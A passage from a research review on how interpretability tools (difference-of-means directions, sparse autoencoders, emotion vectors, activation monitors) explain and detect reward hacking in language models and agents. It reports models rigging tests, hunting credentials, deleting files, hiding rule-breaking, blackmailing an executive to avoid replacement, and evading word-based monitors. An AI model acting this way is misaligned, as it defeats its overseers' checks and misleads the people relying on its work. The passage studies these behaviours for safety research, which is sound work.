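The study did not include the Haiku model, but a feature for reward-model biases that is active in every conversation looks like a trace of this kind. The resemblance is only partial, because the traces appeared on unrelated web text, while the bias feature was almost always inactive on plain prompts. Perhaps the feature became linked to conversations because all the demonstrations of biased answers were conversations. If so, the narrow training could have caused the constant activity that made the feature easy to find.

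*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools which succeed on planted behaviours may not help with ones that arise naturally. For reward hacking, the largest difference between the two is probably the documents describing the biases. A model that finds a flaw in its reward by trial and error has usually not read a description of it, so it may have no feature for that flaw. Its graphs might then look more like the chocolate graph, with apparently harmless task features leading directly to the rewarded behaviour.

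## Coding models trained on tests that can be cheated

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on faulty tests. The models found the flaws through reinforcement learning, which is how reward hacking usually arises. Unlike the model with the planted goal, they did not read about the flaws or practise on examples of exploiting them. The researchers identified three directions in the main model's activations that relate to cheating, and the model cheated less when all three were removed. They did not test whether any direction influences another.

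### How cheating took over

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters. It trained on about 3,200 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and received only the problem statements. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, which had three known weaknesses in how it compared answers, ended a run and was configured. A complete test suite supplied the gold reward.

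Beigi and colleagues sorted solutions with a proxy reward of at least 0.8 by their gold reward. They counted a solution as a hack if its gold reward was below 0.1, "narrow-honest" if it was between 0.1 and 0.8, and "robust-honest" if it was at least 0.8. These categories depend only on scores, so they are open to the objection in *Countdown-Code* that a clumsy program can look like a cheat. Requiring a gold reward below 0.1 makes this misclassification less likely but does not rule it out.

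The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. Narrow-honest solutions became more common for a while before outright hacks replaced them. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164, and the hack rate levelled off near 0.65. The hack rate also depended on model size, reaching only 0.08 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.48 in one with 7 billion under the same training.

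The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, it defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct and described 11% as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

### Three abilities and their directions

The researchers proposed that this kind of cheating requires three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct (*correctness*), predicting whether the tests will accept it (*acceptance*), and explaining how a solution could pass the tests without doing the task (*exploit*).

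To measure these abilities, the researchers showed the same problems and candidate solutions to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and asked each checkpoint one question per ability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stayed the same, a change in the scores had to come from the model and not from what it was writing at that stage. Asking directly also uncovered more than reading the model's reasoning did, since about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

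The researchers next looked for a direction in the activations for each ability. They recorded the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ on the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. For ability $k$, they put the examples that went on to score 4 or 5 in a group $P_k$ and those that scored 0 or 1 in a group $N_k$. The direction is the difference between the two average activations:

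$$v_{k,\ell} = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{i\in P_k} h_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{i\in N_k} h_\ell^{(i)}$$

If activations had only two entries, and averaged (5, 2) in the high group and (1, 2) in the low group, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0). The second entry is 0 because its average is the same in both groups. Anthropic used a similar method to find emotion directions for Claude.

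A common test of such a direction is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On examples the researchers had held back, the AUC was 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for acceptance and 0.85 for exploit. It fell slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, on a type of exploit they had left out.

Difference-of-means directions are easy to compute, but they include everything that differs between the two groups. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They computed one direction by comparing sentences about cheating with the rest of the model's reasoning, and another by comparing sentences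 in which it declined to cheat with the rest. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, though one would expect them to point in opposite ways. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts, and Meek and colleagues suspect that the directions share a component for finishing the task. They removed this component by scaling the two directions to the same length and subtracting one from the other.

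The three directions found by Beigi and colleagues could also track things other than the intended abilities. For instance, the exploit direction might partly track whether the solution in the question is a cheat. The researchers checked for this, and the directions still worked on examples that were not hacks. But the researchers chose in advance which three abilities to look for. An SAE might have divided the same activity into twenty features, or found one that nobody had thought of.

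### Removing the directions

To test whether the directions matter for behaviour, the researchers chose one layer for each ability and removed the part of the activation that lies along its direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. They chose $\alpha$ on separate validation problems.

Removing all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, directions computed from shuffled labels, or a direction for success at coding had less effect on the hack rate. Removing the three directions lowered accuracy on coding tasks without the flawed tests only from 61% to 59%, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%. The drop in cheating is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of making the model worse at programming.

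However, the cheats did not turn into correct programs. Ordinary failures became more common and narrow-honest solutions rarer. The researchers conclude that the directions help the model fit its solutions to the tests, and they do not present the ablation as a clean remedy. If the hack rate started near its final level of 65%, more than half of the cheating remained. Either other parts of the model can also produce it, or the three directions capture only some of the relevant activity.

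The directions came from questions about finished solutions, but removing them changed the solutions that the model wrote itself, so at least some of the same activity must matter in both situations. However, the joint ablation removes the directions for all three abilities at once, so it cannot show which abilities the cheating depends on or whether they form a causal chain.

### Order in training and causal order

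The table shows when each ability crossed a threshold during training and around which layer its direction became detectable. The order in which the abilities appeared suggests a chain but does not establish one.

| Ability or behaviour | Step, from activations | Step, from answers | Layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Acceptance | 43 | 47 | 28 |
| Exploit | 96 | 103 | 34 |
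| Sustained hacking | – | 164 | – |

The order fits a plausible account of learning, in which the model learns to tell right from wrong solutions, then learns what the tests accept, and finally works out how to exploit the difference. The three abilities also help predict later hacking. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5%, those that scored high on all three for many of the cheating solutions had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those that rarely did.

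A feature graph describes what influences what inside the final, frozen model, and an ability that appeared early in training might have no effect there on one that appeared later. Explaining an exploit is harder than judging whether a program is correct, so a model that was improving at everything would cross the same threshold later for exploits, even if the two abilities were unrelated. An early ability can also matter only during training. Knowing what the tests accept may have helped the model discover an exploit, but once the exploit had become a habit, the final model might use it without predicting anything about the tests.

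The order of the layers is only slightly better evidence. Activity at layer 28 can affect layer 34 on the same token, but not the reverse, so an edge from acceptance to exploit could exist. Whether it does depends on what the layers in between compute.

One could test for this edge by freezing the final model, removing the acceptance direction around layer 28, running the later layers, and measuring the activation along the exploit direction at layer 34. If the edge exists, that activation should drop more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction.

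Overlap between the two directions complicates this test. Acceptance and exploit scores had a correlation of 0.58, so their directions probably overlap. Each layer adds to a running total, so anything removed at layer 28 is also missing from what reaches layer 34. Suppose, for illustration, that the activation has a component of 4 along acceptance and that the cosine similarity between the directions is 0.5. Removing acceptance then takes 4 × 0.5 = 2 off the exploit component, even if no layer in between uses acceptance. If the exploit component fell from 5 to 1, only half of that drop would be evidence of an edge.

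A further intervention could show whether the cheating depends on the edge. The experimenter would remove acceptance again but hold the exploit component at its original value of 5, doing both for as long as the model was writing its solution. If the model went back to cheating at its usual rate, acceptance would be acting mainly through exploit. If it still cheated less than usual, acceptance would also be affecting the output by another route.

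Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that the graph would need more than the three nodes for correctness, acceptance and exploit. At about step 180, they copied the model and continued training the copy with the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, yet it still showed all three abilities on about 73% of the cheating solutions it was asked about, almost the same as before. Llama 3 8B Instruct showed a similar gap after training on the flawed tests. It had the highest score for the abilities in a comparison of smaller models, but a hack rate of only 0.48. Something else has to determine whether a model that knows how to cheat does so, and the three nodes don't represent it.

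When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps of gold reward, sustained hacking took 22 steps to return, compared with 164 to appear the first time. They link the quick return to abilities the model had kept. The model may also have kept the cheating habit in a suppressed form, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### One set of features for the whole of training

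With SAEs, researchers would not have to choose the abilities in advance, but comparing SAEs across checkpoints is difficult. Two separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily and may divide the activations differently, so feature 500 at one checkpoint need not correspond to feature 500 at the next. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the original model and all its checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Each feature keeps the same direction throughout, so the researchers could measure its drift by subtracting its average activation in the original model from its average after the last training step.

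Du and colleagues applied this to mathematics rather than coding. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps with a reward for correct answers inside a required format, such as an answer tag. The changes were gradual, mostly limited to about ten features, and larger in the late layers. Features active on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps grew stronger, while features more related to the content of the problems, such as objects and units, weakened.

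This suggested that the model had mainly learned to present its answers in the required way. To test whether the strengthened features were enough to produce this behavior, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the original model. The table gives percentages of answers, with steering at the most effective strength.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
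|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the gain from training, and steering in random directions did not show the same peak. Doubling the steering strength reduced correct answers in the required format to zero, so the match depends on choosing the right strength.

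Du and colleagues tested the necessity of a different group of features, which seemed to be involved in arithmetic. Ablating these in the trained model lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2% when correct answers in any format were counted. Ablating a group of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. Neither group passed both tests, since the formatting features passed only the test of sufficiency and the arithmetic features only the test of necessity. The SAE left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the ablations were inconclusive in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

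One training run by Du and colleagues produced something close to a lookup table. On the training problems, the model's replies shrank from 205 tokens to 9, containing little more than the answer, while its reward stayed high. On other problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking. The model may have memorized the training answers, which would explain how it could answer correctly without showing any working.

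A good next step would be to apply a fixed SAE to the coding models' checkpoints. This could show which features grow stronger as hacking begins, including any not covered by the three abilities. Since the nodes would stay the same, researchers could also estimate the edges between them at each checkpoint and see whether a particular edge appears before the cheating does. They would then have to test that edge by intervening in the final model.

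### Monitors that read activations

Several studies from 2026 use activations to detect reward hacking while a model is writing. Such a monitor needs only a score that is higher when the model cheats, not a causal graph. Still, testing how well the score carries over to new situations helps check what the activations represent.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three open models using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For each model, they trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks. They then trained SAEs on the activations, and a classifier to tell from the SAE features which adapter was in use. They tested the classifier on these adapters and on others trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared its classifications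 with GPT-4o's. The F1 score, which falls with both missed cheats and false alarms and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00.

These are good results, but the classifier learned to distinguish the two adapters, not to detect cheating. The adapters may also differ in tone, length or subject matter, and the classifier could use any of these differences.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, then tried the same monitor on agents in a text-based household game. They had added actions that earn proxy reward without completing the task, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. The results for Qwen, one of the three models, show how badly the score can mislead:

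| Share of reward-hacking data in training | Average monitor score | Actions that exploit the reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The adapter with the highest score rarely exploited the reward, and the one that exploited it most had a slightly lower score. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general state that leads the model to cheat only in some situations. In line with this, they predicted undesirable next actions much better when they also used the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation. Similarly, the bias features in the planted-goal model were active in every conversation, but what the model wrote also depended on topic features. A graph of the game-playing agent would need to show how the monitored activity combines with features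 for the available actions.

Labelling each act of cheating directly avoids the problem with adapters, but the choice of label still matters. For *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 answers by Qwen3-8B to CodeContests problems, using prompts that told it to pass the tests by any means. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests. Monitors trained to detect only successful exploits were then poor at recognising attempts to cheat in general, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 when comparing answers to the same problem. Most of these AUCs were below chance, meaning that the monitors tended to rate attempts to cheat as less suspicious than honest work. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts counted as successful exploits, so the monitors were trained to treat nearly all the others as innocent. When Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempt as cheating, the AUCs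 rose to between 0.96 and 0.998.

Their best activation monitor that needed no extra run of the model had an AUC of 0.987 across both versions of the task. A simple classifier that used only the finished code and tests reached 0.985, so most of these cheats could be detected without activations. Activations have the advantage of being available earlier, and combining them with the code features raised the AUC to 0.997.

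Jiang and colleagues also used their activation monitor as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. A strong penalty reduced this to between 1% and 5% and raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%. In one setting with a weak penalty, cheating stayed at 81%. A monitor based on the words in the code failed as a penalty because the model learned to cheat without those words, and the monitor's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation monitor kept working over the few hundred steps they tested. Longer training might teach a model to cheat with different internal activity, which would make any earlier feature graph out of date.

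Monitors may also need adjusting for each kind of task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) fits separate classifiers for different environments, including coding and medical chat. It labels each response by whether that response actually exploited the reward, but it chooses the layer to monitor using the same test data it reports scores on, which tends to inflate the scores.

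Meek and colleagues went beyond monitoring and used their cheating direction to intervene. Whenever the activation along the direction $u$ exceeded a threshold $\tau$, they reduced it to that threshold:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; u\cdot h - \tau)\,u$$

This leaves the model unchanged most of the time. It cut cheating on the impossible tasks from 27% to 3% or lower without a significant loss of performance on solvable ones, which is evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. Written instructions against reward hacking did about as well, reducing cheating to 2%. The same direction also reduced reward hacking on tasks outside programming, but only after the researchers chose new thresholds, because typical activations differed on those tasks.

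They also steered the model along this direction while it wrote short stories in which a character faced an awkward question. Steering towards cheating made the characters lie more often. The direction therefore seems to cover some wider form of dishonesty, so it would not by itself explain why the model rigs a particular test.

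## Claude on impossible coding tasks: competing explanations of cheating

Researchers usually name a direction after the examples they used to find it, but the direction may affect behaviour for another reason. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that adding a direction labelled "desperate" made Claude cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that this direction may track Claude's situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion that causes the cheating.

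### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

Anthropic's researchers experimented on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experienced each one. Claude wrote about 1,000 stories per emotion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The researchers ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Emotion vectors come from contrasting activations, much like the difference-of-means directions in the coding models.

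To test whether vectors made from stories respond only to emotional words, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and wanted advice. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's answer, and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors must therefore reflect something about what the dose means, which could be a counterpart of fear or an estimate of danger.

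The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write, including the emotions of fictional characters. High activity therefore doesn't mean the model is in a lasting mood, and Anthropic stresses that the results don't show whether it feels anything. Anthropic claims that the vectors are functional, meaning they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people.

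### The "desperate" vector and the impossible tasks

No honest solution could meet the requirements of the coding tasks, but a program could pass by exploiting the tests. This makes it easier to tell cheating from clumsy programming, because an honest attempt should fail.

In one task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, Claude noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a fast shortcut. It used the shortcut, which passed the tests but didn't work for lists in general.

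Activation of the "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when Claude considered cheating and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

The researchers then steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Subtracting "calm" also increased reward hacking, and it filled the model's reasoning with capitalised outbursts and remarks about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased reward hacking just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

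Together, these results are good evidence that the vector influences cheating. Its activity rises before the model cheats, and steering changes how often the model cheats. If steering only disrupted the network, "desperate" and "calm" would probably not have opposite effects. The model's composed reasoning also makes it less likely that steering simply makes the model write desperate sentences and then continue in the same spirit.

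The effect also appears outside programming. In another test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it.

None of these experiments traces the steps between the vector and the action. *When emotion descriptors fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes work by Wang and colleagues that maps "emotion circuits", the attention heads and neurons involved in expressing emotion in text. Such a circuit might explain the capitalised outbursts. But Claude sometimes cheated without such outbursts, so cheating and emotional wording may arise through partly separate paths.

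### What Anthropic examined in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same vectors to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic also used an SAE trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and persona vectors, which come from contrasting the model's activations when prompts tell it to adopt different personalities. Another tool, the activation verbalizer, is a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words. It can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears repeatedly in its descriptions.

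The researchers used different tools on different kinds of episodes, which matters for the disagreement with Peiris. A dash in the table means the system card reports no results from that tool.

| Episodes | SAE features | Emotion vectors | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts flagged by monitoring | Yes | – | – |
| Aggressive actions, such as hunting for credentials | Yes, with steering | – | Yes |
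| Destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission | Among the candidates for steering | Yes, with steering | – |
| Concealment of wrongdoing | Yes | – | Yes |
| Repeated failure, sometimes followed by reward hacking | – | Yes | – |

The researchers monitored training with SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activity was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched the file system for files related to how its task was scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.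 The feature helped the researchers find this episode, but its activity alone does not show that it caused the search.

Steering one SAE feature had a more complicated effect. A user had asked the model to push a signed change to a code repository, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them elsewhere and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, but the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

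Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is objectionable. A feature graph would then have one edge from the feature to the action and another to refusal, with the edge to refusal having the stronger effect when the feature is very active. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. A researcher who tried only one strength could get the sign of the feature's effect wrong.

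To study destructive actions, the researchers cut off real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue them. Adding vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". When no vectors were added, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity of the positive emotion vectors and lower activity of the negative emotion and persona vectors.

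In rare transcripts, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it, while features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active.

The episodes of repeated failure are the most similar to the impossible coding tasks. Vectors such as "desperate" and "frustrated" became more active when the model kept failing, in some cases before it hacked its reward. In one episode, the model had to prove an unprovable inequality. "Desperate" rose during its genuine attempts and dropped when it settled for proving a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model returned to this approach 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when it briefly doubted it would work. Towards the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

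The activity of these vectors again closely tracks the course of an episode. But the system card reports only that activity here, with no steering experiments, so the causal evidence about desperation and cheating still comes from Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also compared the model before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks was among the behaviours that increased most. The researchers found it hard to attribute this increase to particular features, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. This makes it harder to follow one set of features through the training of a coding model, because a feature's edges can change even when its direction and level of activity stay the same.

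### Peiris's objection

Peiris, a physicist at Cambridge, accepts that steering with the emotion vectors changes behaviour, but questions what the vectors represent. They may represent functional emotions, with something like desperation pushing the model towards extreme measures. Or they may represent features of the situation that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as how severe the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Stories about desperate characters are often also about characters with no good options, so a vector extracted from such stories could easily represent both the desperation and the lack of options.

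This would explain why "desperate" falls as soon as the model finds a way forward, even a dishonest one. Peiris explains the false proof in the same way, arguing that "hopeful" and "satisfied" rise because the model is presenting finished work, although it has not proved anything. I think this example is weaker than she suggests, because a person who wrongly believed a proof was correct would also feel satisfied. Emotions usually follow what a person believes, so both hypotheses predict that the vectors will track apparent success.

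Peiris also argues that if desperation were driving the behaviour, adding more should make the model visibly desperate, yet the model stayed composed while cheating. But an internal state could affect a decision without affecting the tone in which the model explains it, which is how Anthropic interprets the result. Peiris later writes that adding "desperate" changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. That conflicts with the increase in cheating that Anthropic measured and that she describes earlier.

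Peiris's argument from the destructive actions is more interesting. Negative emotion vectors make these actions less likely, but desperation, also a negative emotion, makes reward hacking more likely. Anthropic can reply that different negative emotions have different effects. Nervousness may cause hesitation while desperation causes recklessness, and reducing the "nervous" vector did increase blackmail in the blackmail tests. Peiris answers that the emotional explanation becomes hard to refute if each kind of misbehaviour can have its own emotion. Her own explanation is also hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which situations lead to which behaviour.

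She also notes that the vectors for "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect on destructive actions. This would make sense if both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. But they could also be separate features that both increase deliberation, a later feature that prevents the destructive action. That would produce the same result without any shared representation of the situation.

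The general point about the method is harder to dismiss. Anthropic chose the 171 emotions before looking at the activations, so these tools cannot detect anything perpendicular to all of the emotion vectors. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that details of the stories' settings may have partly confounded the vectors. Peiris argues that this would happen with any vector built from human emotional categories, because the situations come with the emotions.

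### The cross-checks Peiris proposes

Peiris proposes using both kinds of tool on the same episodes, mainly by applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes, for which the system card reports only SAE features and verbalizer descriptions. If the emotion vectors changed little while the features for concealment were strongly active, the vectors would fail to capture much of what matters for this behaviour. A monitor that tracked only desperation would miss it.

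Researchers could also compare the directions themselves, which would require no new transcripts. Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 for the top three ("hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged"). The same calculation for the concealment features would show whether they are similarly related to the emotion vectors.

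For reward hacking, the more relevant check is to apply SAE features to the episodes of repeated failure. Peiris asks whether features for reward hacking become active before, during or after the rise in "desperate". If they become active before or during the rise, she would count desperation as a correlate of the situation, not a cause of the hack.

The timing would be useful to know, but it would not settle the question, whichever feature came first. A feature for cheating might become active first because the model briefly considers a shortcut, and desperation might then make the model more likely to take it. If "desperate" came first, the shrinking number of options could still have caused both. Flat emotion vectors during concealment would show that concealment doesn't depend on them, but cheating on the impossible coding tasks still might. Peiris would also like to see both tools applied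 to simulated war games, and she recognises that identifying the right representation may require interventions.

### Two graphs with the same steering result

The disagreement can be drawn as two small graphs. In the emotion graph, a shortage of options leads to desperation, and desperation leads to cheating:

$$\text{few options left} \;\to\; \text{desperation} \;\to\; \text{cheating}$$

In the situation graph, the shortage of options causes both, and desperation has no influence on cheating:

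$$\text{desperation} \;\leftarrow\; \text{few options left} \;\to\; \text{cheating}$$

Both graphs predict that "desperate" will rise after each failure and that cheating will tend to follow. Both also contain an arrow from the situation to desperation, so evidence for that arrow doesn't favor either graph. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the negative affect that Mythos 5.1 expresses in deployment almost entirely to task failure, as we would expect on either account.

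If steering added only desperation, cheating would increase under the emotion graph and stay the same under the situation graph, so the increase that Anthropic found would rule out the situation graph. But if Peiris is right about the stories, the "desperate" vector also contains part of the representation of having few options, so adding the vector changes both desperation and that representation.

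An invented example shows the problem. Let $E$ be the amount of desperation in the activations at some layer and $S$ the amount of "few options left", along two perpendicular directions $e$ and $s$. The vector extracted from the stories is a mixture:

$$v = 0.8\,e + 0.6\,s$$

Suppose that after several failures $E$ is 2.0 and $S$ is 1.5. Suppose also that earlier layers have already computed $E$ from $S$, so changing one at this layer doesn't alter the other. The score for cheating is $3E$ in the emotion graph and $4S$ in the situation graph, so both give 6.0 before any intervention.

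Adding $2v$ raises $E$ by 1.6 and $S$ by 1.2. The score increases by 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 in the emotion graph and by 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 in the situation graph. The table shows the score changes for this and three other interventions.

| Intervention | Emotion graph | Situation graph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add $2v$ | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Remove everything along $v$ | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Add $2v$ but hold $S$ at 1.5 | +4.8 | 0 |
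| Add $2v$ but hold $E$ at 2.0 | 0 | +4.8 |

Steering and ablation give the same results in both graphs, so trying more steering strengths or more tasks would not distinguish them. The graphs give different results only when the experimenter adds the vector while holding one of its components at its original value.

Both explanations may also be partly right. If the score were $1.5E + 2S$, adding $2v$ would still raise it by 4.8, but holding either $E$ or $S$ fixed would halve the increase. Desperation would then be a real but partial cause of the cheating.

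### Separating the two in a real model

We are not given $e$ and $s$ for Claude. To find them, researchers would need examples in which desperation and a lack of options occur separately. They could write stories about people who despair despite having plenty of choices, and neutral descriptions of situations with only one move left, such as a chess position. Contrasting each set with suitable controls would give one direction for desperation and another for having few options. If the directions still overlapped, as acceptance and exploit probably do in the coding model, the researchers would have to remove the shared part before holding one of them fixed.

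They should then check the directions on the coding tasks, because a direction learned from chess positions might have little to do with failing software tests. One version of a task could allow the model to report that the tests are impossible, and another could omit that option. The direction for having few options should be less active in the first version, even if both versions are worded equally unemotionally.

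Once they had both directions, the experimenters could repeat Anthropic's steering test. They would add the "desperate" vector throughout each attempt but keep the "few options" component at its value from an unsteered run on the same text. If cheating increased as much as before, that would support the emotion graph. They would also need to raise the "few options" component while holding desperation fixed. If cheating increased in that test, it would show a path from the situation to cheating that bypasses desperation.

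Researchers could also represent the situation with SAE features, which don't require choosing its description in advance. In the credential episode, Anthropic found features for persisting after a failure, changing approach and using a fallback method. Similar features may be active on the impossible coding tasks. If so, researchers could add the "desperate" vector while holding those features at their unsteered values. If the extra cheating disappeared, the vector's effect would depend on these features, although desperation might still be what activates them. If the extra cheating remained, some other feature of the situation could still be responsible, because an SAE at one layer will not capture everything the model represents about its options.

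## Game-playing and robot agents that act over many steps

Each failed attempt at an impossible coding task changed what Claude read next. Similarly, when an agent plays a game or controls a robot, each action changes its environment and so affects its next input. A graph of one pass through the network ends at the action, so it leaves out the action's later effects. Researchers have found features and small subnetworks in such agents and tested some of them by intervention, but no published study appears to include a feature graph of a game-playing agent that hacks its reward.

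### One pass and a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. A feature active at one step can influence a later action in two ways. It can change the current action, which alters the world and therefore the next observation. It can also change the agent's memory, if its network has one.

An invented example shows how much a one-pass graph can miss. Suppose a boat-racing agent earns points for hitting targets, and one target reappears shortly after each hit. The agent has learned to circle that target instead of finishing the race. Let $z_t$ be the activation at step $t$ of a feature for "target nearby", and let $a_t$ be how sharply the boat turns:

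$$a_t = 0.5\,z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.6\,a_t + 0.2\,z_t + \dots$$

Turning keeps the target in view, which activates the feature again at the next step. The term $0.2\,z_t$ is what memory carries over, and the dots stand for influences that don't depend on earlier steps. The table shows how the total amount of turning over a long run changes if an experimenter removes one unit of $z$ at a single step.

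| What can respond to the change | Change in total turning |
|---|---:|
| The current action only | −0.50 |
| The current action and memory | −0.63 |
| The current action and the world | −0.71 |
| Everything | −1.00 |

A one-pass graph gives the first row, which is half of the true effect. The experimenter would replay the images recorded in a normal run to get the second row, so that the world can't respond, and hold the memory at its recorded values to get the third. Memory alone adds 0.13 and the world alone adds 0.21, but together they add 0.50, because some paths go through memory at one step and through the world at another.

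The one-pass graph would also not reveal the hack. It would show "target nearby" leading to a turn, as it might for a boat that was racing properly. The hack is a loop in which turning brings the same target back into view, and part of that loop happens in the game, outside the single pass that the graph covers.

Language-model agents usually store their history in their text rather than in a separate memory. An attribution graph covers only one token of that text, and in a game, other players or the game itself add more text between the agent's turns. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small agent of this kind. It sorted nine objects into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules, which never assign the same shape to the same bucket. The agent saw whether the game accepted each move but not which rule applied. Its weights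 were frozen, but it could switch to the other rule after a rejection because the rejection became part of its input.

One SAE feature was active when the agent opened by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that worked about half the time. Another was active when it sent squares to bucket 2, which only the other rule allows. Explaining a switch between rules would require a graph of the first move, the game's reply, and a graph of the second move. Tan and colleagues found possible nodes for these graphs but did not estimate edges or ablate any features. They also trained the SAE partly to predict the agent's actions, so some of its features should match those actions.

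### A small subnetwork in DreamerV3

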